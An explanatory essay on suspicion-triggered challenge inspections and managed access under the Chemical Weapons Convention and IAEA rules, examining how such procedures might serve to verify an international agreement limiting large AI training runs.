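# Challenge inspections and managed access as models for suspicion-triggered AI verification

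## What suspicion-triggered inspection is and why it is held in reserve

Many arms control treaties include verification, meaning procedures that let the parties check whether the others are keeping their promises. Much of it consists of routine inspections, which are scheduled or randomly chosen and imply no accusation. Some treaties add stronger measures that a party may use only if it can state grounds to suspect a violation. These measures are the treaty's suspicion-triggered tier, and the evidence or event that allows a party to use them is the trigger.

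The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, provides for both routine and suspicion-triggered inspections. In the routine process, a government formally declares a plant that handles certain toxic chemicals, and inspectors later visit to check that the declaration is accurate. According to figures published by the American Chemical Society, inspectors carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

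Suppose one government has satellite pictures and an informant's account pointing to nerve agent production in a warehouse that another government never declared. Routine visits cover only declared sites, so they will not reach the warehouse. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the first government, called the requesting state, can ask for a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on the other's territory and have inspectors go there "without delay". It must supply the information behind its concern. The inspected state has to let the team establish the relevant facts, but it may protect installations and data that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Arms controllers call this negotiated entry managed access.

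### The two organizations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out both sorts of inspection. Its 193 member states elect a 41-member Executive Council, and its permanent staff, the technical secretariat, includes the inspectors.

The founders of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear programs into weapons programs. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe the IAEA as having wide powers to inspect but almost none to punish. If its 35-nation Board of Governors believes that a state is breaking the rules, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or go further. The IAEA's own reserve measure is the special inspection, a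 visit beyond the routine ones that it may seek when its information is not enough to verify compliance. The agency can request this inspection itself, whereas under the chemical treaty a state has to make the accusation.

### What an inspector of AI development might examine

Developers produce large AI models by running many thousands of specialized chips at a time in data centers. The computation that produces or improves a model is called a training run, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest runs of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. A run follows code that the developer wrote and leaves logs, which can record what the chips were doing and when. It produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights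 has the model.

The same paper sorts ten ways of checking on all this into three groups. Some are national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote monitoring. Others depend on special features in the chips. The rest require the inspected state to give inspectors access to data centers, chip factories, or AI developers, where they could interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review code. Inspectors can see how big a data center is by walking through it, but to learn whether a forbidden training run took place there, they would probably also need chips that keep activity logs.

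Hardware is easier to check than the models themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, points out that computing power is physical and countable and comes from few suppliers, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to the brief, current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outside party. It also notes that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, so any fixed FLOP limit soon becomes outdated.

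### Why keep the most revealing access back

A government that intends to comply may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which state A wants assurance that state B is not secretly arming. B chooses how open to be. More openness raises τ, the chance that A notices in any one period if B is arming, but it can also let A learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race.

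For B to keep its promise, cheating must not pay. In slightly condensed notation, that requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where k is the cost to B of one period of secret arming, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and G is what B gains by being armed rather than punished. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war. It is the most that A can offer as a reward and later withdraw. The factor δ discounts the future. The square bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or because it has not yet succeeded and A notices anyway. The inequality therefore sets a floor under τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

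The security requirement also sets a ceiling on openness. The more A learns from inspections, the more it would gain by turning on B, and past some level of openness the deal no longer produces enough to keep both sides in it. If the floor is above the ceiling, no level of inspection works and the states make no agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling, and a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

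The historical cases fit reasonably well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. In the harshest example, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials mostly read his refusals as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Saddam had not feared inspections would endanger his regime, Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. Nobody can prove that, but in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

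States have found several ways to limit the secrets an inspection exposes. One is to narrow what the inspector sees. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. Its later plan covered a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Another way is to send a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether the state is complying. That works as long as both sides trust the inspectorate, but the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN teams in Iraq.

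The suspicion-triggered tier limits access over time instead. Coe and Vaynman's model has no such tier, since B is either open or closed, but adding one is a natural extension. If inspectors get the most revealing access only after less revealing checks have turned up something odd, an honest state will seldom have to grant it and will give away less over the life of the agreement, while a cheating state will face it when it has most to hide. START I, which covered American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, paired routine inspections with short-notice inspections of suspect activities in this way.

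Holding suspicion-triggered inspections in reserve protects honest parties less as false alarms become more common. If routine checks wrongly flag an honest party every other year, holding inspections in reserve does little to spare that party from them.

### What an unused right is worth

The right to a suspicion-triggered inspection may stop deterring cheating if nobody uses it. For it to deter, a routine check or an intelligence report has to raise suspicion, someone has to be willing to act on it, and the inspection has to find the evidence. If governments are almost never willing to act, a potential cheat can ignore the risk that an inspection would find evidence.

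Governments have reason to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection, because a request openly accuses another government. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls on parties to refrain from unfounded requests, and if a state abuses the right, the Executive Council considers whether it should bear some of the cost. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out" an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. NIPP is criticizing arms control in general and American habits, not inspection rights in particular, but the same reluctance would affect any government considering a request. It probably grows the longer the right goes unused, since the first request in decades looks more hostile than the tenth in a year.

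No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter century. This is what one would expect whether the right to request one had lost its force or had deterred everyone from violating the convention. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the cases where states had grounds to request an inspection and did not.

### A reference agreement for AI

A treaty can make it less politically difficult to request an inspection by letting a neutral staff make the request. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a hypothetical treaty that does this. Mark Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, and his treaty is specific enough to serve as a reference agreement for testing the older models.

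In it, the United States and China each declare in advance any training run that will use more than a set quantity of computation on covered chips. An undeclared or unmonitored run above that threshold is a violation. National law requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat receives a narrow selection of those records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. When the evidence suggests noncompliance, the secretariat requests managed access. For example, if the records account for the work of 60,000 chips at a site where the inventory lists 100,000, that is a discrepancy, a gap larger than measurement error can explain, and could serve as a trigger. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are.

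The agreement doesn't cap anyone's AI, but it gives each side warning of the other's large training runs. This makes surprise less likely and reduces how much both must prepare for it. Daley acknowledges that this presupposes both sides want warning. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to announce its progress. A two-party agreement is also a simplification, because other countries host chips and cloud services too. And computation is only a proxy for ability, because better algorithms get more out of a permitted run, and some models gain new abilities from extra computation when they are used, without a new training run.

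The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe is severe for AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates arms control. In Daley's account of their work, what matters is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to identify and stand apart from civilian industry, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places large computing clusters between the two, because they are visible but the same cluster may serve a commercial product, permitted research and an intelligence agency. A monitor checking that a run stayed below the threshold might ask about chip numbers, connections, utilization and network traffic. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilize computing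 power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

Daley expects these pressures to reinforce one another. Fear of exposure leads a state to share less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which renews the fear of exposure. Daley wants monitoring channels that can show whether a state is complying without exposing other information. He doubts that anyone can break the cycle completely, because how much doubt is tolerable is a political judgment, as it was when Washington and Moscow bargained over the number of test-ban inspections in 1963.

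Inspectors also have little time. If they confirm a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished it and copied the weights, the finding comes too late to warn the other side. Daley therefore asks for a rapid challenge process, which is hard to reconcile with any design that makes the upper tier slow and difficult to invoke.

### Civilian safeguards and bargains between rivals

The right precedent for such an agreement is less obvious than it seems. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that people who apply nuclear history to AI often confuse IAEA safeguards with arms control verification. Safeguards apply within a single state, to establish that its civilian nuclear program is civilian and to detect in good time any diversion of material that could be used in a weapon. In arms control verification, states check that each other's behavior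 matches what they agreed. This has no standard form, and has ranged from extremely intrusive verification under the 1987 missile treaty to entirely remote monitoring stations that detect nuclear tests.

Daley's agreement is between rivals, but its accounting system resembles the IAEA's. The secretariat counts declared chips and runs, much as nuclear inspectors count material, but the other government is a competitor that would benefit from anything else the inspectors saw. The chemical treaty also combines features of both, with routine visits to civilian industry and a right for one state to challenge another. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been more political than technical, and they expect the same for AI.

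### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international AI agreement gives anyone a right of inspection. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss rules, not to agree on a treaty, GDN Online reported. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

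UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, made the most ambitious official call on November 23 at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify those risks. The formal request from Barbados asked member states only to "begin discussions", according to a UN News story carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The proposed contents include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, but not on-site inspection.

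## How a chemical weapons challenge inspection runs

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the main steps of a challenge inspection. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, supplies the detailed rules and most of the deadlines. No challenge inspection had taken place as of July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The best guides are therefore the treaty text and commentaries on it, such as the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, which explains how American negotiators understood each paragraph.

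### Asking for an explanation first

A government that suspects another of cheating can start by asking it for an explanation, either directly or through the Executive Council. The Council must forward the question within 24 hours, and the other state then has ten days to answer. If the requesting state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more. The Council may then have the Director-General, who heads the technical secretariat, assemble a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. If the matter is urgent, or 60 days pass without a resolution, the requesting state can seek a special session of all the member states, which requires the support of a third of them.

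On March 5, 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used this procedure to ask the Council to obtain clarification from Russia about Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. They believe that he died of epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that only the Russian state had both the means and the motive to poison him. *Déclaration de la France prononcée par la délégation française* (Permanent Representation of France to the OPCW, 2026) lists their four questions: how the toxin got into Navalny's body, what Russia had done to find those responsible, how long Russia had run a chemical weapons program based on epibatidine, and why it had not declared that program.

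Russia replied on March 13, within the ten-day limit, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). France wrote to the Council again about the exchange on May 4, sixty days after the request (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). The request was at least partly a public accusation, because a government that denies having an epibatidine program can't answer the last two questions as the five governments worded them.

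Asking for clarification first also warns the suspected government, giving it ten days to dismantle any hidden production line before it has to reply. Under Article IX, states should seek clarification "whenever possible", but the *Article-by-Article Analysis* confirms that they may go straight to an inspection.

### What a request has to contain

In the earlier example, the government that suspects an undeclared warehouse can ask the Director-General whether inspectors are available before it files a request, without naming its target. If the secretariat is overloaded, the government can delay filing rather than wait in line and risk a leak.

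The request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It names the state to be inspected, the team's point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also specify which provision the other state may be violating, how and in what circumstances, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The American negotiators took this phrase to mean that a state need not hand over sensitive intelligence. The government in the example could submit its satellite pictures and leave out the informant.

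The requesting state can provide the location after it files the request, as long as the Director-General can pass it on 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. This gives the suspected state less time to prepare the site. The delay matters most when that state sits on the Executive Council, because Council members see the request as soon as it arrives, perhaps days before the formal notice. The state would then know that inspectors were coming, but not where. Many Council seats go to countries with large chemical industries, and the United States has an understanding with its regional group that it will always hold one.

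The requesting state specifies the location and draws a perimeter around the area it wants inspected. The line must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the inspected state has to give access within the perimeter but can keep inspectors out of particular buildings. Without the 10-meter gap, a perimeter could follow a building's outer walls, which might force the state to open that building.

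### How the Council can stop a request

The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes it down. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps correct it if necessary, but has no power to judge whether the suspicion is justified. The inspected state has no right to refuse.

Once it receives the request, the Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

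Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member Council. If the requesting and challenged states are both on the Council, only 39 members can vote, so nine can prevent a block by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand share ten seats. If one of those ten members challenged a Council member from another region, the other nine could protect the request by not attending.

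This rule was a compromise between some developing countries, which feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should happen, and the United States and others, which wanted inspections to be automatic. The second group got most of what it wanted. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Council's other decisions on matters of substance require a two-thirds majority. Under that rule, a requesting state would have needed 28 votes in favor. Instead, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it within 12 hours.

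### From notice to entry

Suppose the government that controls the warehouse receives notice of the inspection and its location at 6 a.m. on Monday, and the inspectors land at 6 p.m., after the minimum 12 hours' notice. The government has until 6 p.m. on Tuesday to accept the requested perimeter or propose another. It must bring the team to the edge of the site by 6 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours after the landing.

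If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, until 6 a.m. on Saturday. The government must let the team in by then, 108 hours after the landing. Whoever runs the warehouse will have had five full days since the notice. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, not counting briefings, so it would end by about 6 p.m. on the following Tuesday unless the government agreed to extend it.

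The inspected state has the stronger position in the perimeter talks because its own proposal takes effect if they fail. Its proposed perimeter must enclose the whole requested area and should stay close to the original line. But most of the rules here are worded with "should", and according to the American analysis, the state can ultimately draw the line wherever it likes around the requested area. A wider perimeter would keep the inspectors' instruments farther from the buildings during the talks. The state would still have to open the requested area, since the 108-hour limit applies to that area whichever perimeter is adopted.

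The process is much faster at a declared plant, where the official boundary normally serves as the perimeter and there is little to negotiate.

| Latest time, in hours after the team lands | Undeclared site | Declared plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected state starts recording departing vehicles | 12 | 12 |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 | 24 |
| Team enters | 108 | 27 |
| Inspection ends, not counting briefings | 192 | 111 |
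| Total from minimum notice to entry | 120 | 39 |

The negotiators wanted a challenge inspection of a declared facility to come with no more warning than a routine inspection. Routine inspections allow between 39 and 123 hours, depending on the type of facility. As a result, an undeclared warehouse, where a cheat would presumably hide production, gets about three times as much warning before a challenge inspection as a declared plant does. That is almost as much as a plant handling the lowest-risk class of listed chemicals gets before a routine inspection.

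The rules are faster for declared plants because the governments that declared them have already accepted inspectors there. The American analysis also assumes that these plants have fewer unrelated secrets to protect than an undeclared site, which could be an air base or a company's research laboratory. The faster rules do not cover the rest of the industrial site around a declared plant, or ordinary chemical plants declared only because they make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

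All the deadlines for access run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, and arriving may be the hardest part. Every request must name a point of entry, yet the OPCW found that 51 of its 193 member states had not designated one by the end of May 2025. States must also give inspectors two-year visas, but 20 had sent no usable information about visas. Fewer than half had arranged standing clearance for chartered aircraft or explained how they would speed up clearance. If flight clearance came two days late after the notice had gone out, the suspected government would gain two days without missing any access deadline.

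### Keeping the evidence on the site

A state could empty a warehouse in five days, so Part X says it must record every vehicle that leaves the requested area by land, air or water, starting 12 hours after the inspection team lands. The state can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, or use chemical detection equipment that the team provides. It can also send some of the inspectors ahead to do the recording themselves, which would make its account more believable.

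Once the inspection team reaches the perimeter, it takes over monitoring what leaves the site. Inspectors identify the vehicle exits, log and film the traffic, and may go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there.

In the slowest case, nobody has to record anything for the first 24 hours after the notice. The suspected government keeps the records for the next 24 hours, and the inspectors watch for the last 72. A government that was cheating would move the worst evidence on the first day. The requesting state might see trucks leaving in its own satellite images, but no procedure in Part X would detect them.

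The inspectors may also examine traffic leaving the site. The inspected state can restrict what they see of a vehicle, but must then make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected violation. American negotiators insisted on a right to inspect "vehicular traffic" rather than "vehicles", so that inspectors could not demand to search every truck. Inspectors may not search anyone or anything entering the site, or people or personal passenger vehicles leaving it. In the American reading, personal passenger vehicles include privately owned cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles, but not government, military or commercial vehicles. The United States was partly protecting its own citizens, whose constitution forbids unreasonable searches.

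During the 72 hours of talks, the inspectors can look for traces of chemicals in a band up to 50 meters wide around the outside of the perimeter. They can take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent there, and point monitoring instruments inward. They don't need the inspected state's permission for this, but they have to negotiate every sample inside the perimeter. The site can keep operating in the meantime, because the exit checks may not unreasonably hamper or delay its normal work.

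Letting people and private cars leave unsearched does limited damage in a chemical inspection, because a reactor vessel does not fit in a car and production may leave residues in the soil or waste water. The same exemption would do far more damage in an inspection of an AI developer, because an employee could carry out a model's weights on a pocket-sized drive. An operator could also delete training logs without anything leaving the building. Exit monitoring like that used in chemical inspections would therefore be fairly effective at keeping chips on the site but would do almost nothing to preserve records.

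### The team, the observer and the search

The Director-General picks the team from a list of inspectors designated for challenge inspections, keeps it as small as the job allows, and excludes nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state. A government can object to individual inspectors when the secretariat proposes them for the list, but not after an inspection has begun.

The Director-General also turns the request into a mandate, the team's working instructions. Trapp, a chemist who advised on the treaty negotiations and then spent 13 years in the technical secretariat, says this step is needed because whether a state has broken the treaty is a legal and political question. Someone has to translate it into technical questions that inspectors can answer. At the warehouse, the team might have to establish whether a particular nerve agent or one of its breakdown products is present.

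At the site, officials first brief the team on safety and layout, and may point out equipment, papers or areas that they consider sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The team then writes an inspection plan and negotiates with the inspected state, under the rules of managed access, over what it will see and do. Wherever possible, inspectors must begin with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable and move to more intrusive ones only as they judge necessary. For instance, they might look into a storage room from the doorway and ask for samples only if they saw something that the room's declared use did not explain. They may not seek information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, or keep any irrelevant material they collect by accident.

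The requesting state can send an observer, who may be one of its own nationals or someone from a third country. The observer may travel to the perimeter, stay in contact with the requesting state's embassy throughout, and make recommendations, which the inspectors can ignore. The inspectors have to keep the observer informed of their findings as they work. This lets the requesting state check that they are investigating the right question, but it also brings a rival government's representative to a site that may hold unrelated secrets. The inspected state therefore controls how far inside the observer may go. It can also refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

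### The report and the penalties for abuse

The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its home base, and the Director-General sends it to both states and the Council. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can ask the secretariat to keep information unrelated to chemical weapons confidential, but the secretariat decides. The final report goes to every member state, but the secretariat keeps the detailed evidence in a protected appendix.

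The inspection team's report must present its factual findings and assess whether the team received enough access and cooperation to carry out its mandate, and how much it received. Inspectors cannot force their way in, so this assessment is the main protection against obstruction. If they found no nerve agent but never saw half of the warehouse, every government in the convention would learn both facts.

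The Council then reviews whether any violation occurred, whether the request fell within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. Whether the Council can rule on the first question is disputed. According to the American analysis, it may address governments' concerns about a violation but not decide whether one took place, because the United States and others wanted each state to judge for itself. Trapp acknowledges that the negotiators disagreed, but infers from the Council's majority voting that it does have the power to decide.

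The negotiators gave the inspected state an explicit right to demonstrate its compliance, to reassure developing countries that feared harassment. A requesting state that abuses the procedure may have to pay a share of the cost, and the Council can ask it to put things right. If it doesn't, the Council can recommend that the full membership suspend some of that state's rights under the convention.

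Article IX does not define abuse. A search that finds nothing can't be enough by itself to prove abuse, since a government may have good grounds for a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. But because a requesting state may lawfully withhold its intelligence, the Council could have to judge that state's good faith without seeing its best evidence.

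## Managed access and shrouding

The people running an undeclared site may have five days to clean it up before inspectors enter. But Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, cites experts' view that modern equipment can detect traces of chemical agents in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. In his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), he concludes that the outcome would then depend on whether the inspectors can reach the vessel. They have to negotiate that under managed access.

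### The bargain

Paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X set the terms of managed access. The inspected state must let the team inside the requested perimeter, but the two sides negotiate how much of any particular place the team sees. The state may protect national security, sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges it to allow "the greatest degree of access" compatible with its constitution. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way. It may not use any of these protections to hide a violation.

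Suppose the suspected warehouse contains a locked room where a company is developing a new pesticide. The government can keep inspectors out of the room, but it must then try to show that nobody is making nerve agent there. It might let the inspectors look in from the doorway or take a sample from the drain outside.

These duties give the state wide discretion. Under the American reading in the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a state must have a legitimate reason for restricting access but does not have to reveal it. The convention also leaves "sensitive installation" undefined, so a state can interpret the term broadly. A state that makes every reasonable effort has met its obligation even if the effort fails. An inspection could therefore fail to answer the original question even though the state followed every rule on access.

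At an undeclared site, inspectors also need the inspected state's agreement to interview staff, examine documents or take samples, all of which they have a right to do in routine inspections. The convention's challenge inspections thus cover far more places than its routine inspections do, but give inspectors less power once they are there. The exception is declared plants with a standing inspection agreement, where inspectors keep their usual access within the limits of that agreement.

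It is unclear who prevails if the inspectors and the inspected state cannot agree on managed access. In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through a hypothetical challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarizes their discussion, including the view that a state can use a managed access technique only if the inspectors agree to it. Under the American analysis, however, the state may take whatever measures it considers necessary, and inspectors must "fully respect" them. In practice the state's guards control the doors, so a team that objects can do little except record the restriction in its report.

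### What each measure hides

Part X lists several protective measures. According to the American analysis, the negotiating states considered them normal and reasonable, but an inspected state may also take other measures.

The state may remove sensitive papers from offices. This protects information such as customer lists and unrelated military contracts, but inspectors may need papers as evidence. The experts in Washington wanted the team to include people who could audit production records, purchase orders, invoices and overtime sheets, both to check the site's stated purpose and to find new leads. If a filing cabinet is empty, inspectors cannot tell whether it held a trade secret or an order for nerve agent ingredients. The state can reduce this doubt by handing over selected records, and British officials found that paperwork already required by domestic regulations could help.

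Shrouding means covering equipment, displays or stores so that inspectors cannot see them. A sheet over a machine hides its design and controls but usually not its size or position, so inspectors may still be able to rule out some uses. They cannot tell, however, whether the machine has been making pesticide or nerve agent. The inspected state decides whether to lift part of the cover. Wiping a surface under the sheet for residue might show which chemical the machine made without exposing its design, but the state would have to agree to that too.

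The state may also shroud computers, log them off and turn off devices that display data. This hides recipes, process settings and any electronic record of what the plant has been making. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so its inspectors could have made only limited use of those records. They could also look for physical evidence elsewhere on the site, but in an inspection of an AI developer most of the evidence would be on the computers.

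Samples may provide the strongest evidence, but the state can restrict what inspectors learn from them. The team's main instrument separates a mixture into its compounds and identifies each one, which could reveal a company's secret ingredients. The state may therefore limit the analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's three lists, called schedules, and their breakdown products. The OPCW enforces such limits with "blinding" software, which had five levels in 2002. At the strictest level, the chemist learns only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, which covers toxic chemicals and ingredients with little or no permitted use. The software hides which chemical it found and how well it matched, so the chemist cannot be sure the machine is working.

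Blinding also makes the test narrower than the ban. The convention prohibits any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, but the software does not report unscheduled ones. A state producing a new agent could therefore pass the test. The team would have to send samples to an outside laboratory to look for such an agent. Inspectors also can't make up for a weak test by taking many more samples, since the secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyze about five to seven on site. Tucker records the alternative of running the analysis in front of the inspected state's officials. This would let them see what the inspectors did with the data, but the chemist would still learn what was in the sample.

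In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. For example, one inspector might walk through a pilot plant, where a company tries out a new process, while the rest of the team waits at the door. This limits how many outsiders see the process, but a chemist working alone may miss something that a munitions specialist would recognize, and no colleague can confirm what the chemist saw.

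### The odds of random selective access

A state with many sensitive buildings can offer to open only some of them and let the inspectors choose which. This is called random selective access, and the same method works for rooms within a building. Suppose a site has N buildings, g of them contain evidence of a violation, and the inspectors open n at random. The chance that they open at least one guilty building is

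P = 1 − C(N − g, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every building they open is innocent.

If inspectors enter 5 of 20 buildings, chosen at random, they have a 25% chance of finding a violation confined to one building. If two buildings contain violations, the chance of finding at least one is about 45%, and if ten do, it is about 98%. The method is much better at finding munitions spread across many bunkers than at finding one hidden laboratory. A government that expects inspectors to use it has a reason to keep everything prohibited in one building.

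Finding nothing in a few buildings is only weak evidence of compliance. Suppose the inspectors initially put the chance that one of the 20 buildings contained a violation at 50%, and otherwise expected none. After opening five buildings and finding no violation, they should still put the chance of one at about 43%.

These figures assume that the inspectors choose buildings at random and recognize the evidence if they open the right one. But Part X lets them select buildings "of their choice", so they can use whatever they know. If reliable intelligence narrows the possibilities to eight buildings, inspectors who open five of them have a 63% chance of finding the evidence.

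In the hypothetical inspection that the experts discussed in 2002, the host country allowed the team into 5 of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, picked at random by room number. If only one room held evidence of a violation, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of seeing it. The five rooms contained only fume hoods. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the hosts refused access because it was not among the rooms picked.

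Some of the experts thought this was probably a misuse of the method, which works best when buildings look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several argued that the inspectors should first have walked through the laboratory with all the doors open and then chosen five rooms to examine closely. When rooms differ visibly, inspectors who choose at random can't use the differences to decide which ones to examine.

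The hosts also refused to let the team sample drums of apparent chemical waste and offered treated waste water and blinded analysis instead. By the end, the inspectors had gained some access to every structure on the site but still had unresolved questions.

### From "anywhere, any time" to the 1992 text

The United States originally proposed much less restricted inspections. According to a U.S. Army account, the relevant part of the treaty goes back to an American draft of 1984, which people came to associate with the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". The draft's actual wording was narrower and referred to unimpeded access to places controlled by the inspected state's government. Read literally, that would have covered a state-owned Soviet chemical plant but perhaps not a privately owned American one.

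Britain then carried out six practice challenge inspections at its own facilities over two years, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. The government wanted to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting its secrets, particularly at sensitive sites. It said that Britain was the first country to do practical work of this kind and that others had followed. The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) presented the results to the negotiators in Geneva in July 1990. Conference on Disarmament records also list a June 1992 report by Spain on its own trial inspection.

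At the 2002 workshop, John Walker of the British Foreign Office reported that no building was so sensitive that the hosts could not provide some access if they prepared carefully. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspect they were being led. In one British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information. Keeping a real secret from a rival's representative could therefore look much like hiding a violation.

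These trials are good evidence that an honest government can protect its secrets during an inspection. They are weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a government that was cheating, because testing this was not their stated purpose. The trials that various countries had held by 2002 also used teams of about ten inspectors, while the workshop's scenario called for 30 at a large industrial complex.

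In June 1992, the chairman of the negotiations circulated the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which lists challenge inspections among the major issues in the final compromise. By then the United States had moved far from its 1984 position, and Asada names it as one of the most vocal supporters of the constitutional exception in paragraph 41. As in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators ended up defending limits on a kind of inspection their own government had first proposed.

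Critics thought the United States had given up too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief from a conservative American think tank, calls dropping "any time, anywhere" inspections a concession that helped speed up the negotiations. Another Heritage paper, *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, argues that inspectors could never catch a violator who was serious about concealment, partly because many chemicals used in weapons also go into fertilizers and pesticides. This overstates the difficulty, because production leaves residues and a large stockpile is hard to hide even from inspectors who see only a quarter of the buildings. But the criticism is much stronger for a small laboratory whose owners can restrict both the rooms inspectors enter and the tests they run.

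### Managed access in nuclear inspections

The IAEA adopted its own version of managed access in 1997 in the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary nuclear inspection arrangements. The protocol provides for complementary access, which in principle lets inspectors visit any place in a country to resolve a question or inconsistency in the information the country has supplied. Asada points out that the agency can use complementary access without a specific suspicion of a violation.

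Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can request managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build nuclear weapons, or to meet safety and security requirements. The arrangements may not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Article 7 is stricter than the chemical treaty because it requires that inspectors be able to resolve the question. Under the chemical rules, a government could cover a machine, try hard to explain it, and comply even if the inspectors were still in doubt.

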